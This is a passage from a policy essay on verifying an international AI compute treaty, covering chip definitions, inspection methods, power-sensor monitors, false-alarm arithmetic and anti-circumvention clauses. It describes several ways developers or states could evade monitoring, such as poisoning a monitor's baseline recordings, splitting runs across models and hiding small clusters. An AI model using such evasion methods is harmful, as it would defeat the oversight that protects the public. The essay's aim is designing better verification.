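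"Inference-only" would also need a careful definition. A Toronto start-up, Taalas, already makes a chip, the HC1, with the parameters of one small Llama model fixed in the silicon. As AI Central's *Hardwired* explains, it still has writable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that fine-tune the model. A developer could train an adapter elsewhere and use such chips to generate the practice attempts for reinforcement learning. The definition should therefore cover changes to the model:

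> An inference-only chip is one whose physical design prevents it from running any model, adapter or other modification that the technical body has not approved.

The losses would fall partly on the industry that makes and trains on today's chips, and partly on everyone who would have benefited from better models. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Scher and colleagues considered a ban on all new AI chips but chose monitoring instead, because the chips are valuable for permitted uses. Inference-only chips would preserve some of that value, but factories would need time to produce them in quantity, and governments would have to guard the existing chips in the meantime.

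Secret chip production looks like a smaller problem for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly today. A covert factory would become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for dangerous training, but by then a hidden data centre would be even harder to find than the factory.

China would probably make its chips openly. Fithian said it has come closer than any other country to a complete domestic supply chain, though it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still described China as short of chips in December 2026. Even so, its government has been willing to go without American chips. Brookings reported that by mid-May, no H200s had been sold to the ten Chinese companies Washington had approved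 as buyers, because Beijing objected.

Under a halt to production, China would have to stop building the industry that could end its dependence on foreign suppliers. The halt would also preserve China's large disadvantage in chips, since by Fithian's account the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Japan accepted unequal limits in 1922, when it agreed to a smaller navy than the United States, but it had left the naval treaty system by 1936. A treaty might work better if it let China freely make or buy inference-only chips, so that China could catch up in using AI without adding to anyone's capacity to train it.

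## Checking how chips are used and finding undeclared ones

Once a treaty has defined the chips it covers, the parties need to check how those chips are used and whether anyone has failed to declare any. For each obligation, a drafter should be able to name a fact that shows whether a party has complied, someone with the right to observe that fact, and a deadline for doing so. Without all three, the other parties have to take compliance on trust.

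| Obligation | Observable fact | Who may observe it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a model's compute below 10^24 FLOP | Chip records that agree with saved copies of the model and with power readings | Inspectors at the site | Before the run reaches the ceiling |
| Keep covered chips in declared sites | Serial numbers on the racks | Inspectors at the site | At every update of the register |
| Keep unverified chips switched off | No current in the supply cables | Inspectors and their sensors | Continuously |
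| Run no undeclared cluster | A building whose power use or cooling equipment nobody can explain | Other parties from outside, then inspectors | Within days of the suspicion |

The last column matters because 10,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. An inspector who relied on the chip register, which is updated every 90 days, might not learn of it until three months later. Some obligations fail on the second column. For example, Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and no camera or meter can show whether an activity does that.

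### Correct declarations and complete ones

Inspectors have to establish whether a party's declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and complete (nothing is missing). They can check correctness by visiting the declared sites, but to check completeness they need evidence from other sources that could reveal undeclared ones.

Syria's chemical weapons programme shows that inspectors can confirm everything a country declares without finding what it left out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. In January 2026, after a change of government, inspectors visited a military base that held undeclared items and found 14 large storage containers, according to the convention's inspectorate, the OPCW (2026). In March, a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred sites besides the declared ones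 might have been involved in the old government's programme, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the AI problem in the same way. For declared computing, inspectors check that it produced the models the owner says it did and that those models have the required properties. For undeclared computing, they check that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

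### Verifying one declared run

Suppose a company declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP at a site with 2,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the chips should finish in about 12 days.

As a first step, the company saves a copy of the model every hour, along with a list of the data used since the last copy. It calculates a hash of each file and gives the hashes to the inspectors. A hash is a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes, but it does not reveal the file's contents. The company can therefore keep its model secret but cannot alter its records later without detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of "proof of training" and says it still needs research.

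Next the inspectors count the chips, check the serial numbers and install cameras and seals so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. The count tells them how much computing the company has to explain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". The owner lists what the chips did, the inspectors check the list, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If inspectors assume the fast 8-bit format at half the rated speed, a forbidden run needs about

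10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 281,000 chip-hours

The company's 2,000 chips supply 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it has to account for just over 80% of them. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 72 million and has to account for 99.6%. Unexplained hours can also add up from month to month, because the limit applies per model, not per month. Over a year, the large site would have to account for about 99.97% of its chip-hours. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, it would have to account for only 68%. A low ceiling therefore makes declared sites harder to check, as well as making hidden ones harder to find.

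Inspectors need measurements that do not depend on the company's own software. In the newest demonstration, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe clamped to the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of the declared work, which was answering users and sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different. The data it learned from included no examples of AI training. During a day of tests, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

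Programs that learn to detect training from examples of it have trouble with unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson cites a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which such a program was 98% accurate overall but caught one unfamiliar disguise only 43% of the time. The newer method avoids that problem, but it needs recordings that contain only the declared work. If an operator trained a model during the recording sessions, the program would learn to accept training and give no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors therefore have to control the sessions, spread them over several days, and later test the program with known training runs. Kimpson tested the method on one chip and one small model. A commercial site that serves dozens of models would need recordings of each, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across thousands of chips.

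Network traffic provides separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would tap everything entering or leaving a cluster and keep a record that both sides trust for later checks. The device is so far a schematic design.

The inspectors then pick parts of the run at random and repeat them. They load one of the saved copies, feed in the listed data and see whether they get the next copy. If the company falsified a share f of the segments and the inspectors repeat k of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

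1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are false, inspectors who repeat 60 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 0.4% are false, the margin at the large site, they would have to repeat about 750 for the same chance. They also need a computer that neither side can use to steal the model or fake the result, and they have to allow for some mismatch between results, because AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice.

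*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 post, estimates how strict checks would have to be at sites whose operators say they only run existing models. Inspectors would need to account for more than 95% of the computation, or keep the share of output that could carry hidden data below 0.01%, or have the chips' memory erased every few minutes. Existing prototypes left about 1% of output unexplained, and the author knew of none that met any of the three standards. In a later, more hopeful note, the author expects prototypes of some of these methods within months. The 95% standard is meant to slow training substantially, but it would not keep training at a large site below 10^24 FLOP.

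Finally, inspectors stay at the site. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires continuous verification at every declared cluster. It lists inspectors, cameras, sensors, features built into chips, declarations of workloads and re-running of workloads as possible methods. The American nuclear regulator already stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The article also lets the technical body limit how chips operate. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, wiring chips in groups of 128 with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. A group could still run models for users but could not be used efficiently in a large pre-training run. The restriction would probably limit reinforcement learning less, because it needs less communication between chips.

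If the technical body finds that its methods cannot give enough assurance, article VII(3) requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This is the best feature of the article, because it works even if every clever method fails. But article III lets the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could veto a finding about its own data centres. The drafter can reverse the default:

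> AI chips at a declared site shall remain switched off unless the technical body has certified, within the past 30 days, that it can verify their use. The technical body shall grant the certificate if the site meets the criteria in the Annex.

A veto now leaves the chips off. The second sentence is there to stop either government from shutting down the other's data centres by refusing to certify them.

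### How many alarms would be false

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which sounds tolerable until somebody installs it on a large number of chips. Suppose there are 100 declared sites with 10,000 chips each, and every chip has its own sensor. At Kimpson's rate, each site would have

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,140 false alarms an hour

Inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms at the same time. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about three chips at a site will be giving false alarms at any moment. Hidden training on 1,000 chips would set off hundreds of alarms, so a threshold of 50 would catch it and would almost never be reached by chance.

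That holds only if the chips' false alarms are independent, and often they would not be. A software update or a new customer can change the current in thousands of chips at once. Suppose this happens once a month at each site, which makes 1,200 innocent alarms a year. Suppose also that one site trains secretly during the year and the monitor has a 95% chance of catching it. The share of alarms that are genuine is

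0.95 ÷ (1,200 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0008

or about one in 1,260. A government that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would almost always be wrong, and inspectors who had looked into a thousand software updates might not look very hard at the next alarm.

Suppose operators have to announce changes in advance and hand over records after an alarm, and that this explains 99% of the false alarms. Twelve false alarms remain, and the share of unexplained alarms that come from a real violation becomes 0.95 ÷ 12.95, or about one in 14. Inspectors could investigate thirteen cases a year thoroughly. These assumptions are invented, and the last is generous because it supposes that the guilty site cannot produce a convincing explanation. But under them, requiring announcements and records improves the odds about ninetyfold without any change to the sensor.

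Kimpson points out that an alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training, and compares it to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry. The treaty should give it the same effect:

> Within 48 hours of an alarm, the Party shall give inspectors the records for the chips and period concerned. An alarm does not establish a violation. If the Party does not provide the records, it shall switch off the chips until it does.

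The party thus has a duty that inspectors can check by the clock, even while the cause of the alarm is still in dispute.

### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and the layers would make up for one another's failures.

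How much the six layers would help depends on whether they are independent. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independent layers would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and perhaps intelligence too. If these three layers, which rely on people, succeed or fail together, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 6%. Baker and colleagues think these are also the only layers states could use with little preparation. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially.

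The study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is stricter, since 2,000 H100s could reach it in about six days. The study's conclusion therefore supports a high ceiling better than it supports the MIRI draft's.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification harder. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve fast, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. On those assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly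 verified data centre to run confidential checks.

Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic about the near term. They agree that most methods need years of research, but they think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if necessary, because inspectors with enough access can replace much of the missing technology. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 digest of their report, notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. So the two studies differ mainly over how much states will let foreigners see. Governments that refuse to admit inspectors to their data centres will have to wait for the verification hardware.

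| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Chips are where the owner declared them, or are switched off | Usable now, with access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Violations at declared or hidden sites | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | A group cannot efficiently join a large pre-training run | Probably needs minor changes to existing equipment |
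| Power sensors | A chip is doing undeclared work | Demonstrated on single chips |
| Network taps | Traffic matches the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Re-running samples | Records match what the chips computed | Needs a trusted computer and more accurate methods |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip runs only what its owner declared | Perhaps two years to design and test one version |
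| Security features inside chips | Detailed proof of what a chip did | Two to five years, then time to install them |

Switching chips off as a fallback belongs in the first row, because it would let a treaty take effect before the later methods were ready. This fallback would be expensive, since owners would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not track. That expense would give companies a strong reason to pay for research on the later methods.

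### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing.

States would start with national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, though the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers on a building that small look unusual from above, because only about 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A classifier built by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and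 missed all four below that size.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but it could equally come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a load of 100 kilowatts does not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them, but they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure for unhidden sites rests on one open-source study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

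Whether this is good enough depends on the ceiling. Ten thousand hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives other states plenty of time to notice. They would reach 10^24 in about a day, so a treaty with that ceiling would have to rely on tracing chips through registers and sales records instead of on satellites. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracing regardless of the ceiling, because few companies make the chips and a run may be spread over many buildings.

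Article X of the draft protects monitoring from outside. The parties promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them. The wording comes from the arms-control treaties of the 1970s, when the objects in question were missile silos. Chips are always indoors, so a party could say that it had concealed nothing and had merely put a roof on a building. It would be easier to establish a breach if the treaty also required each party to explain what outsiders can see:

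> A Party shall report every site that continuously draws more than 1 megawatt and state each site's use. If another Party identifies such a site missing from the report, the first Party shall explain the site's use within five days and admit inspectors if asked.

A concealed cluster of a thousand or more H100s would break the reporting rule from the day it started running, and nobody would have to prove what it was computing. The rule would not cover smaller clusters. Each party would have to list many smelters and paper mills, but their owners have little reason to object.

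People who work at a hidden site know what it does. Article X(2) protects employees, contractors, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them, requires anonymous reporting channels and obliges the parties to offer asylum. If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Like satellites, these protections therefore work best against large projects. In practice, people's decisions to report would not be independent, and a government would choose its most loyal staff.

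The government most likely to punish a whistleblower is the one that broke the treaty, so asylum is worth little to an engineer who cannot leave the country. Interviews have a similar problem, because Article IX lets foreign officials interview researchers but allows the researcher's own government to oversee the conversation, ostensibly to prevent misconduct. Few researchers would report a violation in front of the government that committed it. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to private interviews, and a training treaty should give its inspectors the same right.

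### Challenge inspections

Checking a suspect building requires an on-site inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* lets any party request an inspection of any place under another party's jurisdiction or control. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that decision. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection and may consider making it pay.

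Scher and colleagues say that they modelled their own challenge inspections on this convention, but they changed the most important part.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft article X(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council stop it | The council must approve by consensus |
| Role of the accused state | Takes no part in the decision | Can block it, if it sits on the council |
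| Warning | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the border | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Inspectors | The head of the inspectorate chooses them | Both the accuser and the accused approve them |
| Number | No annual limit in the article | 20 a year in each party's territory |

As the council's two initial members, the United States and China could each block every inspection of their own territory, and they are the countries that most need inspecting. The draft allows people and vehicles leaving a suspected site to be searched during the 24 hours, which is a sensible precaution, since a computation can stop in minutes but thousands of chips are hard to move in a day. But the 24 hours begin only once the council has agreed. The repair is to go back to the original model:

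> Any Party may request an inspection of any place under another Party's jurisdiction or control, and that Party shall admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the request. The Executive Council may stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members other than the requesting and inspected Parties.

As long as the council has only two members, nobody is left to vote when one asks to inspect the other, so every such request succeeds. The annual limit would then be the main protection against harassment.

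The convention's procedure is encouraging on paper, but according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. The inspectorate has instead carried out other kinds of missions in Syria and elsewhere. It trains for challenge inspections, but 51 parties had not told it where an inspection team could enter their territory, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies.

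Parties may have avoided requesting inspections for several reasons. A request amounts to a public accusation, it may reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused can respond with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish. Some officials and analysts warned long ago that a power nobody used would stop deterring anyone. A training treaty could avoid some of these problems by making such visits routine. If each party had to use at least ten of its inspections every year, and chose some of the sites by lot, a request would no longer imply an accusation. The other parties should also settle arrangements for visas, airports and equipment before the treaty enters into force, while they can still refuse to ratify it.

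### Assurance and secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect sites themselves, while the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. Mark Daley, recounting the dispute in the online magazine War on the Rocks (August 2026), observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

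Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why states so rarely agree to control arms. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. A deal is possible if a little access gives enough assurance, but not if the necessary access would reveal too much, even though both sides would prefer to be limited. In related work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which stay in one place and look like nothing else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons.

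AI data centres are large and consume a lot of power, but a single cluster may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies on the same day. An inspector checking whether a run stayed under 10^24 FLOP might also learn how a company organises its training, which sites do military work and how quickly the country could mobilise its chips.

Better detection technology can make states less willing to be monitored. Sensors can replace inspectors who might look around, but an AI system that is good at finding hidden training in power readings is also good at finding other information in them. Daley gives the example of a series of summary reports that reveals how often a laboratory runs experiments. Governments also have to consider what a rival might extract from today's data with the tools available in ten years.

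Daley's answer is "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else before it reaches the other side, and letting the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. Nuclear scientists have designed a similar system for warheads, in which a sealed instrument measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The difficulty is that both sides have to trust the instrument and need a genuine warhead to compare the others with. Kimpson's recordings of declared work raise the same problem.

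The MIRI draft conflicts with this principle. Article X(3) tells inspectors on a challenge inspection to pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. But article X(4) requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, monitoring data included, and forbids it to filter anything. A Chinese company would have to assume that every power reading from its data centre would end up with American intelligence, and an American company would assume the reverse. The filtering would have to happen inside the monitoring equipment, before the technical body received anything:

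> Monitoring equipment shall report only whether the chips' activity matched the declared work, and the time of any mismatch. It shall keep its measurements sealed at the site for 90 days and then erase them, unless an alarm is unresolved. Both the inspected Party and the technical body may examine the equipment's design and test it at any time.

This provides less assurance. Analysts who saw the raw readings might notice a slow pattern that the equipment was not built to report, and 90 days is too short to catch a deception that somebody reveals a year later. Keeping the hashes permanently would recover some of the lost assurance, since a hash reveals nothing about the file but can show that a record produced later is false.

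The compromise will face its first test at military sites, where article VII(5) favours automated checks that need years of development. Until those checks work, a government that will not let inspectors watch a military cluster would have to let them confirm that the cluster is switched off.

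## Clauses that forbid circumvention in general terms

The wording proposed so far covers only manoeuvres that somebody has already thought of, such as splitting a run or scattering chips among small sites. A developer could still have a finished model with 100 billion parameters write 5 trillion tokens of solved problems, using about 10^24 FLOP, and store them in a library that the model consults later. The model would do better work, but the computation would not count as training because none of the model's parameters would change. Another developer could train three specialist models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and add a program that sends each question to the right one. Users would in effect have a single system that took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, though no model in it would exceed the limit.

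A drafter can write a rule against each known method of circumvention, but not against methods that nobody has invented yet. To cover those, some treaties include a clause that forbids circumvention in general terms.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official decides afterwards what a standard required. The distinction doesn't depend on how complicated a law is, so a forty-page annex on counting FLOP is still a rule.

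Rules cost more to write, because the drafters have to settle every case in advance. Standards cost more to apply, and Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, includes the costs to the private parties who have to work out what the law wants from them. The better choice therefore depends on how often a case comes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 1,000 days to negotiate and one day to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 days to negotiate and ten to apply. The rule is cheaper if the number of cases exceeds

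(1,000 − 100) ÷ (10 − 1) = 100

Ordinary training runs would pass that number quickly, but a new kind of arrangement might turn up twice a year. This suggests using rules for ordinary runs and a standard for new kinds of arrangements.

Rules also misclassify some cases near the threshold. A limit of 10^24 FLOP stops a harmless weather model that needs 1.1 × 10^24 and permits a dangerous model that needs 0.9 × 10^24. Developers also know exactly how far they can go under such a limit, whereas a developer who is unsure where the limit is will usually keep some distance from it.

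Arms-control treaties still rely heavily on numbers, mainly because there is seldom a judge to apply a standard. Scher and colleagues defend their own caps by arguing that numbers prevent disputes over qualitative language. SALT II, the 1979 missile treaty, used such language when it banned systems for the "rapid reload" of missile launchers without defining the term. The Americans informally took it to mean reloading in less than 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, and a congressional panel had warned before the signing that two Soviet missiles already made reloading possible.

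Numerical definitions can narrow a dispute to quantities that can be measured, but they don't always end it. SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and a missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter or weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 percent. The US Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the Soviet SS-25 an "unquestionable violation", while the Soviet Union reportedly regarded it as a modification of an older missile (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*).

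A numerical limit does not help if it counts the wrong thing. The library of solved problems involves no training, so it would remain lawful even if the parties cut the training limit to a tenth.

### Four clauses compared

SALT II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft each contain a clause that applies beyond specific cases. Tax law provides a fourth example. In 2017 governments signed a convention, negotiated through the OECD, that amends many bilateral tax treaties at once. They wanted to stop companies from setting up subsidiaries in a country merely to use its tax treaties, and the convention's main tool for this is the principal purpose test.

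| Clause | Who has to prove what | What evidence is enough | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, article XII | In effect, the accuser has to prove circumvention | The treaty sets no standard | The two governments, if they agree |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, general purpose criterion | The holder of a toxic chemical has to justify it | A permitted purpose, with a matching type and quantity | Each government at home, the parties' council and conference internationally |
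| Principal purpose test | The tax authority has to show the purpose, then the taxpayer can defend the result | Whatever makes the conclusion reasonable on all the facts | The tax authority, then national courts |
| MIRI draft, article II(2) | The accuser has to show unauthorised development above a limit, and the aim is then assumed | "Credible evidence" before any use of force | The Executive Council by consensus, though a party may act first |

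In article XII of SALT II, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* does not define circumvention. The Soviet Union had wanted an explicit ban on transferring the limited weapons to other countries. The United States refused, and the general wording let both sides sign.

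SALT II's non-circumvention clause did not settle whether the United States could transfer cruise missile technology to its allies. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) describes Western European governments' fear that the clause would stop them from obtaining it. The US government insisted that it would not, while the Soviet government reportedly held that a transfer in any form would defeat the treaty's purposes. Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator who opposed the treaty, thought the clause seemed to ban significant transfers of the weapons themselves but could not tell how far it covered components and know-how. The United States later stationed cruise missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union complained of circumvention, and the missiles stayed until another treaty removed them. SALT II never entered into force, so the clause was never fully tested, but ratification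 would not have added a definition of circumvention or a body to rule on disputes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. Even then, the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes" (Alva Myrdal Centre, *CWC*). The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuel; and law enforcement.

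The convention also lists chemicals in its Schedules. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the Schedules determine what inspectors check but do not define the ban. The ban is broad so that it covers future and unknown chemicals, as the US *Senate Executive Report 104-33* also notes. This breadth mattered in 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. No Novichok was on the Schedules, but the convention already banned using one as a weapon. The parties added Novichoks to the Schedules the following year so that the rules on declaration and inspection would apply too. Chlorine is not on the Schedules either, but the convention also bans its use as a weapon, and inspectors found that Syrian forces had dropped it on towns.

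The exception for law enforcement has worked less well. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding more than 800 people, and over 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. Under the American analysis, the type of chemical must fit the purpose, so police may not use nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners, but this does not settle whether they may use an anaesthetic. It took until 2021 for the parties to decide, by a vote that Russia opposed, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement.

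Even the status of tear gas was disputed. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical, so the general test plainly applies to it. The American analysis treats riot control agents as a category the convention defines separately from chemical weapons.

Under the principal purpose test, a company loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The company can keep the benefit if it establishes that granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions. Under the OECD's commentary, officials do not need conclusive proof of intent but should not lightly assume it. Courts have decided few cases under the test.

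An older Canadian case shows how such a test can fail. A company moved to Luxembourg before its owners sold a Canadian shale business, and a treaty exemption then spared it Canadian tax on a gain of more than 380 million Canadian dollars. In the final appeal, the company did not dispute that its arrangements were meant to avoid tax. The Supreme Court applied Canada's own anti-avoidance rule and still found for the company in 2021, by six votes to three. The majority thought that the treaty's drafters had knowingly left the exemption open to companies like this one. A general clause can protect only a purpose that the rest of the treaty supports, so the 2017 convention adds a statement against treaty shopping to the preambles of the treaties it amends.

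Article I of the MIRI draft forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", but it bans activities that advance towards superintelligence only "as described in this Agreement". A state could argue that any activity the later articles don't describe is allowed. It could also cite article II(19), which excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, from the methods used to create frontier models. The library of solved problems would clearly fall under that exclusion.

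Article II(2) then provides that AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if the technical body has not authorised it and it violates the limits in article IV. This presumption is useful against a secret laboratory, since nobody has to prove what its directors wanted. It does not address evasion, because it never applies to a developer that has found a way to stay within every limit.

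The presumption may also be too harsh on the people it reaches, because the draft gives them no way to rebut it. Article XII permits sabotage and even military action, as a last resort, against activities aimed at superintelligence. A hospital that exceeded its allowance by one percent would formally count as engaging in such an activity, although any action against it would have to be necessary and proportionate.

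SALT II used presumptions more carefully. If a cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, it counted as long-range, whatever its owner said. All the launchers near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile bases, counted as launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, even though some held older single-warhead missiles. Each presumption rested on a fact the other side could see, and its only consequence was a higher count.

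### A clause for training runs

A drafter could combine the better features of all four:

> (1) The purpose of the compute limit is to prevent any Party from obtaining, by any route, a system that it could have trained as a single model only by exceeding the limit. (2) Despite any other provision, and except as permitted in Annex A, no Party shall carry out, permit or assist an arrangement whose main effect is to obtain such a system. (3) These arrangements include dividing a system among models designed to work as one, and storing the results of computation outside a model's parameters as a substitute for training. The examples do not limit paragraph 2, which also applies to methods developed later. (4) A Party shall notify the technical body of any arrangement with a feature listed in Annex B at least 30 days before the arrangement begins. If a Party fails to do so, the other Parties shall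 presume that the arrangement breaches paragraph 2 unless that Party shows otherwise.

Paragraph 1 states a narrow purpose because a broad one, such as "to prevent dangerous AI", would let a government denounce every improvement in its rival's algorithms as circumvention. Under the narrower wording, a developer that trains a better model within the limit has not circumvented it, and the parties have to deal with better algorithms by restricting research or lowering the limit. The drawback is that someone must estimate how much compute a single model would have needed to match the suspect system, and experts' estimates could easily differ several-fold.

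Paragraph 2 is based on effect, whereas the tax test is based on purpose. Tax inspectors can look for evidence of purpose in a company's emails, but treaty inspectors will not have access to the minutes of a foreign defence ministry. They can still ask what the developer would have done without the limit. Avoiding the limit is not the main effect of training the three specialist models if customers buy them separately because small models are cheap to run, but it probably is if nobody uses one without the others. The word "main" also covers fewer arrangements than "one of the principal purposes" would, which seems right for a clause that no court will apply.

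The word "assist" comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids helping anyone do what the convention prohibits. According to the American analysis, that ban prevents a state from legally circumventing its obligations by working through someone else.

Lawyers often read general words that accompany a list as covering only similar things, so paragraph 3 states that the examples are not exhaustive. SALT II addressed this problem by describing the devices then used to steer separate warheads to separate targets and adding "other devices which may be developed in the future".

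Disclosure has a precedent in the same treaty. The two sides worried that a pilotless aircraft without a weapon could be a cruise missile in all but name. Each stated that it had no plans to test or deploy long-range ones from aircraft, target drones aside, and promised to tell the other well in advance if that changed. European Union tax law has a broader duty. Since 2018 it has obliged advisers to report cross-border schemes that bear any of a list of "hallmarks", whether or not the schemes are lawful. Annex B could list hallmarks for training:

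- models that serve users as one system and together took more than 10^24 FLOP to train
- more than 10^23 FLOP spent on producing material that the same model will later consult
- joint development with anyone in a country outside the treaty.

The duty to notify is a rule, although it supports a standard. Inspectors can compare an arrangement with the list without deciding whether it is abusive, so hiding the arrangement is a plain breach even if the arrangement itself would have been lawful. In the illustrative model of evasion given earlier, the other parties respond to a discovered plain breach nine times in ten. With strong verification, evasion that the state fails to disclose would then be worth

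6 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = −8.4

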